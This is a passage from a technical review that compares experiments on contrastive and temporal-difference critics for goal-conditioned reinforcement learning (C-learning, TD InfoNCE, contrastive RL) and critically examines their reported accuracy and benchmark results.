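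Before scoring, they also rescaled each predicted distribution to add up to 1. This hides any error that multiplies all of an anchor's ratios by the same factor, and such errors can reverse a choice between actions. A separate check without rescaling partly addresses this problem. It found that the occupancies predicted by Monte Carlo C-learning added up to 1, unlike those from Q-learning. That check used a larger network, with 256 hidden units, and data from the policy under evaluation.

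Eysenbach and colleagues then tested the critic on three simulated walking robots, where no formula gives the true occupancy. They used the critic to estimate the average future state by averaging 1,000 recorded states, each weighted by its estimated ratio. For comparison, they trained a model that predicts one step at a time and ran it forward for 100 steps. The one-step model was accurate over short horizons but got worse as the discount factor rose, whereas both versions of C-learning stayed accurate. The temporal-difference version began to overfit after 3,000 batches, so they stopped training it there and trained the other two methods for 30,000.

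The average future state is a weak test of the ratio. If a robot turns left half the time and right half the time, a critic that predicts it will go straight ahead gets the average right. The reference average also covered only the next 100 steps, which account for 63 per cent of the discounted weight at γ = 0.99.

### Temporal-difference InfoNCE on a tabular grid

Zheng and colleagues tested accuracy in a simpler five-by-five grid, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. They report 125 states, but this is probably the number of state-action pairs (25 cells times five actions). An agent acting at random collected 100,000 transitions. The error was the absolute difference between the predicted and true probability, averaged over all anchors and future states.

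Zheng and colleagues compared TD InfoNCE with C-learning, Monte Carlo InfoNCE and a successor representation learned by temporal differences. All three temporal-difference methods had lower errors than Monte Carlo InfoNCE. TD InfoNCE converged as fast as the successor representation and faster than C-learning. No method's error reached zero when it learned from samples. The successor representation's error did reach zero when it was given the true transition probabilities instead, so they attribute the remaining error to sampling.

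The temporal-difference methods took each next action from the data, so they evaluated the policy that had collected the data, as Monte Carlo training does. Monte Carlo training therefore had the right target in this test, and its larger error reflects less efficient learning, not the averaging over commands discussed earlier.

The paper's best-known number comes from a second experiment on the same grid, with datasets of 1,000 to 10 million transitions. Zheng and colleagues found how many transitions TD InfoNCE needed to match the error each baseline reached with 10 million.

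| Baseline, with 10 million transitions | Transitions TD InfoNCE needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo InfoNCE | 6,500 | about 1,500 |
| C-learning | 77,000 | 130 |
| Successor representation | 520,000 | about 20 |

The claim of "up to 1500×" greater sample efficiency comes from the first row, which compares two ways of minimizing the same softmax loss on one small grid with a random policy. The advantage over C-learning, the other temporal-difference method that works in continuous spaces, is less than a tenth as large.

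This kind of ratio depends on the largest dataset in the study. If the Monte Carlo error barely falls after 100,000 transitions, a study that stopped there would report a gain of about 15 times, while a study of the same methods that continued to a billion transitions would report about 150,000 times.

The baselines may have been limited by optimization rather than by lack of data. Ten million transitions average 80,000 per state-action pair, or 16,000 if the grid really had 125 states, which is enough to estimate T₀ and T almost exactly and solve for the occupancy with the matrix formula. Every method trained for 50,000 gradient steps regardless of dataset size, so a baseline that still had a noticeable error probably needed more steps, or smaller ones. Monte Carlo training is at a disadvantage under a fixed number of steps because it learns from one sampled future per anchor, while TD InfoNCE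 spreads its labels over a whole batch of states.

TD InfoNCE also had lower error than the other methods when all had the same data. With 10 million transitions, its error was 25 per cent lower than that of the successor representation, the best baseline. Unlike the figure of 1,500, this one does not depend on where a flat curve ends.

The two grid studies use different error measures, absolute error and KL divergence, but both give little weight to large relative errors on rare futures. Suppose the true occupancy of a state is 0.001 and the critic predicts 0.002. The absolute error is 0.001, the same as for predicting 0.501 when the truth is 0.5, but the log ratio is off by 0.69 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. KL divergence weights errors by the true occupancy, so it also gives the first state little weight. A critic can therefore score well on either measure and still be unreliable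 for distant goals, which are rare futures.

### Control tasks from 2020 to 2023

The control experiments in the C-learning paper compare the method only with forms of Q-learning. On eight simulated tasks, C-learning ended about as close to the goal as the best baseline, and closer than every baseline when a Sawyer robot arm had to manipulate objects. Eysenbach and colleagues tuned the discount factor for C-learning and the strongest baseline, but left it at 0.99 for the other baselines.

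The 2022 paper that introduced contrastive RL compared four versions of it on simulated control tasks, some of which gave the agent only camera images. The versions were Monte Carlo training with the binary loss (NCE), Monte Carlo training with InfoNCE, C-learning, and NCE + C-learning. The paper reports the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds for each version.

No version was best on every task, so the results give little reason to prefer one loss or one way of training for all of them. InfoNCE beat NCE on three tasks. C-learning also beat NCE on three tasks but did worse on others. NCE + C-learning was consistently among the best.

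NCE + C-learning adds its two losses with equal weight, which corresponds to β = ½ in the mixture described earlier. For g2 from x1 in the five-state example, its optimal critic gives a ratio of 0.6, half the correct value for an agent heading for g2. One of the most successful versions therefore has an optimal critic that is wrong for the policy it trains. Its advantage may come from less noisy training, or from ranking actions well enough despite the bias.

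In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared TD InfoNCE with both Monte Carlo losses on four tasks for a simulated Fetch robot arm: reaching, pushing, picking and placing, and sliding an object. Each task had a version with numerical states and one with 64-by-64-pixel images. The other baselines were imitation, an actor-critic method with hindsight relabelling, and quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL). They ran every method with five random seeds.

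TD InfoNCE matched or beat all the baselines on all eight tasks. On the four harder tasks (pick-and-place and sliding, in both forms), its median improvement in success rate over the strongest baseline was a factor of two. No other method had more than negligible success on the image versions of these tasks. But when a baseline is close to zero, a large factor can mean few extra successes, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that TD InfoNCE also struggles with the hardest image tasks. Success rates differed little between methods on two tasks, so Zheng and colleagues also compared how close the gripper or object came to the goal.

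The baselines used the same network size and batch size, but Zheng and colleagues chose the settings for TD InfoNCE by testing them on two of the eight tasks, pushing and sliding with numerical states. They left C-learning out of this comparison and included it only in the ablation that led them to credit the softmax loss.

They also corrupted observations with probability 0.1 in the tasks with numerical states. TD InfoNCE kept its high success rates, while those of QRL fell sharply. This fits the theory, since QRL's derivation assumes deterministic dynamics and TD InfoNCE's does not. The test doesn't help us choose between contrastive methods, because QRL was the only baseline.

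### Learning from recorded data

The next comparison used AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze after learning only from recorded runs. The scores below are success rates in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Maze and dataset | TD InfoNCE | Contrastive RL | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 84.9 ± 1.2 | 79.8 ± 1.6 | 76.8 ± 2.3 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 91.7 ± 1.3 | 77.6 ± 2.8 | 80.1 ± 1.3 |
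| Medium, play | 86.8 ± 1.7 | 72.6 ± 2.9 | 76.5 ± 2.1 |
| Medium, diverse | 82.0 ± 3.4 | 71.5 ± 1.3 | 73.4 ± 1.9 |
| Large, play | 47.0 ± 2.5 | 48.6 ± 4.4 | 52.9 ± 2.8 |
| Large, diverse | 55.6 ± 3.6 | 54.1 ± 5.5 | 51.5 ± 3.8 |

TD InfoNCE beat contrastive RL by 5 to 14 points on the four smaller datasets, but the two methods scored about the same on the large mazes. If the advantage came mainly from stitching, we might expect it to grow with maze size, since longer routes give more chances to join pieces of different runs. Errors in the bootstrapped weights may build up over longer routes and cancel the benefit, but the experiment does not test this.

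The comparison also varies more than the training method. Zheng and colleagues copied the contrastive RL scores from the 2022 experiments, which used the binary loss, different network sizes and the minimum of five critics. In those experiments, going from two critics to five raised the score on the large play dataset from 41.6 to 48.6, a bigger change than any difference between methods in the last two rows of the table.

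Two smaller experiments tested stitching more directly, in the tabular grid and with datasets of 20,000 transitions. In the first, the recorded runs followed Z-shaped paths, and the agent had to travel between a start and a goal that never appeared in the same run. TD InfoNCE joined pieces of these runs into a C-shaped route, while Monte Carlo InfoNCE failed to reach the goal. We would expect this result from the five-state example.

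In the second test, 95 per cent of the data followed a long path to the goal and 5 per cent followed a short one. TD InfoNCE took the short path, while Monte Carlo InfoNCE took the long one. The theory doesn't predict this Monte Carlo failure. If every run that enters the short path follows it to the goal, the first action on that path leads to a higher discounted occupancy of the goal, so an optimal Monte Carlo critic would rank that action first, however rare it is in the data. The failure more likely comes from having few examples of the short path, or from the free constant in InfoNCE. Zheng and colleagues present the result as evidence that temporal-difference training makes better use of data, which is compatible with the first explanation.

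### Benchmarks in 2026

The comparisons above used networks of two to four layers and policies that output one action at a time. More recent projects, including those by Korniak et al. and Li et al., build on the Monte Carlo version of contrastive RL and test it on larger benchmarks.

Korniak and colleagues used OGBench, a collection of recorded datasets for goal-reaching tasks. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm moves cubes, solves button puzzles or rearranges a scene. The table gives average success rates as percentages. GCIQL is a goal-conditioned form of Q-learning trained by temporal differences, and HIQL is a related method that also chooses intermediate goals.

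| Task group | Contrastive RL | Contrastive RL, three-action anchors | GCIQL | HIQL | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, clean data | 29 | 28 | 28 | 6 | 1 |
| Cube, noisy data | 24 | 26 | 31 | 11 | 7 |
| Puzzle, clean data | 29 | 28 | 37 | 7 | 0 |
| Puzzle, noisy data | 9 | 34 | 40 | 18 | 0 |
| Scene, both kinds | 24 | 44 | 38 | 31 | 7 |
| AntMaze, exploratory data | 8 | 9 | 7 | 25 | 1 |

Contrastive RL is competitive on the clean manipulation data. GCIQL leads overall on the clean puzzles only because of the smallest one, which it solves 95 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for contrastive RL. Contrastive RL does better on the three larger puzzles, and solves the smallest of those 58 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for GCIQL. On noisy puzzles, contrastive RL comes close to GCIQL only with three-action anchors.

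All the methods do badly on the exploratory maze data, and the two versions of contrastive RL, which don't bootstrap, do worse than HIQL. GCIQL bootstraps but averages only 7 per cent, so HIQL's intermediate goals may matter more here than bootstrapping does.

Korniak and colleagues copied the scores for the other methods from the OGBench paper. They gave both versions of contrastive RL a newer kind of policy, tuned its main setting separately for each environment and lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. The comparison with the copied baselines therefore probably favors contrastive RL, but the comparison between the table's first two columns is fair.

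A method's ranking on one benchmark can be a poor predictor of its ranking on another. QRL was the strongest baseline in the 2023 Fetch experiments, but it almost never succeeds on these manipulation tasks.

Korniak and colleagues used JaxGCRL for tasks where the agent collects its own data. Across 11 environments, agents with three-action anchors spent on average 111 per cent more time at the goal. In one hard maze, a two-layer network with three-action anchors matched a 16-layer network with single-action anchors, so depth and the choice of anchor can both greatly affect success even when the loss stays the same.

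None of these tests includes C-learning or TD InfoNCE, so the tests can't confirm or overturn the earlier rankings of the three methods. Contrastive RL did poorly in the stitching experiments by Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, but those experiments are only indirect evidence on this question.

### Accurate critics and successful policies

None of these experiments measured both how far a critic was from the exact occupancy and how well a policy trained on that critic performed.

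| Experiment | What it measured | Compared with exact occupancy | Goal-reaching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-learning, noisy grid | KL divergence of the predictions | Yes | No |
| C-learning, walking robots | Error in the average future state | No | No |
| TD InfoNCE, tabular grid | Average error in probability | Yes | No |
| TD InfoNCE, Z-shaped runs and shortcuts | Route taken | No | Yes |
| Four contrastive versions, 2022 | Success rate | No | Yes |
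| TD InfoNCE, Fetch and AntMaze | Success rate | No | Yes |
| Three-action anchors, 2026 | Success rate, time at goal, accuracy in picking true futures | No | Yes |

The two kinds of evidence can disagree because a policy only needs the actions ranked correctly. Suppose the goal's occupancy is 0.30 after going left and 0.31 after going right. A critic that predicts 0.305 for left and 0.300 for right is off by at most 0.01, but it ranks the wrong action first. Another critic that predicts 0.10 and 0.20 is off by as much as 0.20 and would have looked far worse in the grid tests, yet it ranks the actions correctly.

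The success rate can also change when the critic's accuracy does not. Li and colleagues left the contrastive loss unchanged but added a survival term to the policy's objective, which greatly increased the time a humanoid spent at the goal. Korniak and colleagues found that a discount factor of 0.95 gave better results than 0.99, with both single-action and three-action anchors. The lower discount factor shortens the average delay from 100 steps to 20, so the critic estimates a different occupancy. The better results don't imply that a critic trained with 0.95 estimates its target more accurately than one trained with 0.99.

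A third measurement is how accurately a critic picks out an anchor's true future from a batch. It doesn't require the exact occupancy, so it can be used on realistic tasks, but it compares different states for one anchor, whereas a policy compares different actions for one goal. In the cube task where Korniak and colleagues measured it, a critic that received only the state as input achieved most of the accuracy of one that also received the action, but it would be useless for control because it gives every action the same score.

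Zheng and colleagues also looked for structure in the representations that TD InfoNCE learned in one of the medium mazes. They blended the representations of a start and a goal in different proportions and looked up the recorded states closest to each blend. These states formed a sensible route from start to goal. The result suggests that the representations reflect the layout of the maze, but it provides little evidence that the critic estimates the ratio accurately, since many critics with wrong values could arrange the states in the same order.

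Korniak and colleagues came closest to isolating the critic's effect on the policy. On three datasets where three-action anchors had clearly helped, they trained a critic with single-action anchors to reproduce the three-action critic's values, then used it to train an ordinary single-action policy. For most of training, this policy did better than standard contrastive RL on all three datasets, with relative gains of roughly 30 to 100 per cent. Since the policy could neither plan nor commit to sequences of actions, they conclude that the gains came from better representations in the critic.

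Some of the gain could also come from estimating a more useful quantity, rather than estimating the same one more accurately. They transferred the values by expectile regression, which can penalize underestimates more than overestimates and so favour the better continuations of an action over the average one. In the earlier example with a shortcut and a detour, averaging over the recorded runs gave the shortcut 0.10 and the detour 0.25 for g1. Fitting the same runs with a nine-to-one penalty on underestimates gives the shortcut about 0.35, which puts it first.

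An experiment on a small grid could separate these effects. One could train a goal-conditioned policy with each method, use the matrix formula to compute the exact occupancy of each goal when the policy is commanded to reach it, and record the critic's error, how often it ranks the best action first, and the policy's success rate.
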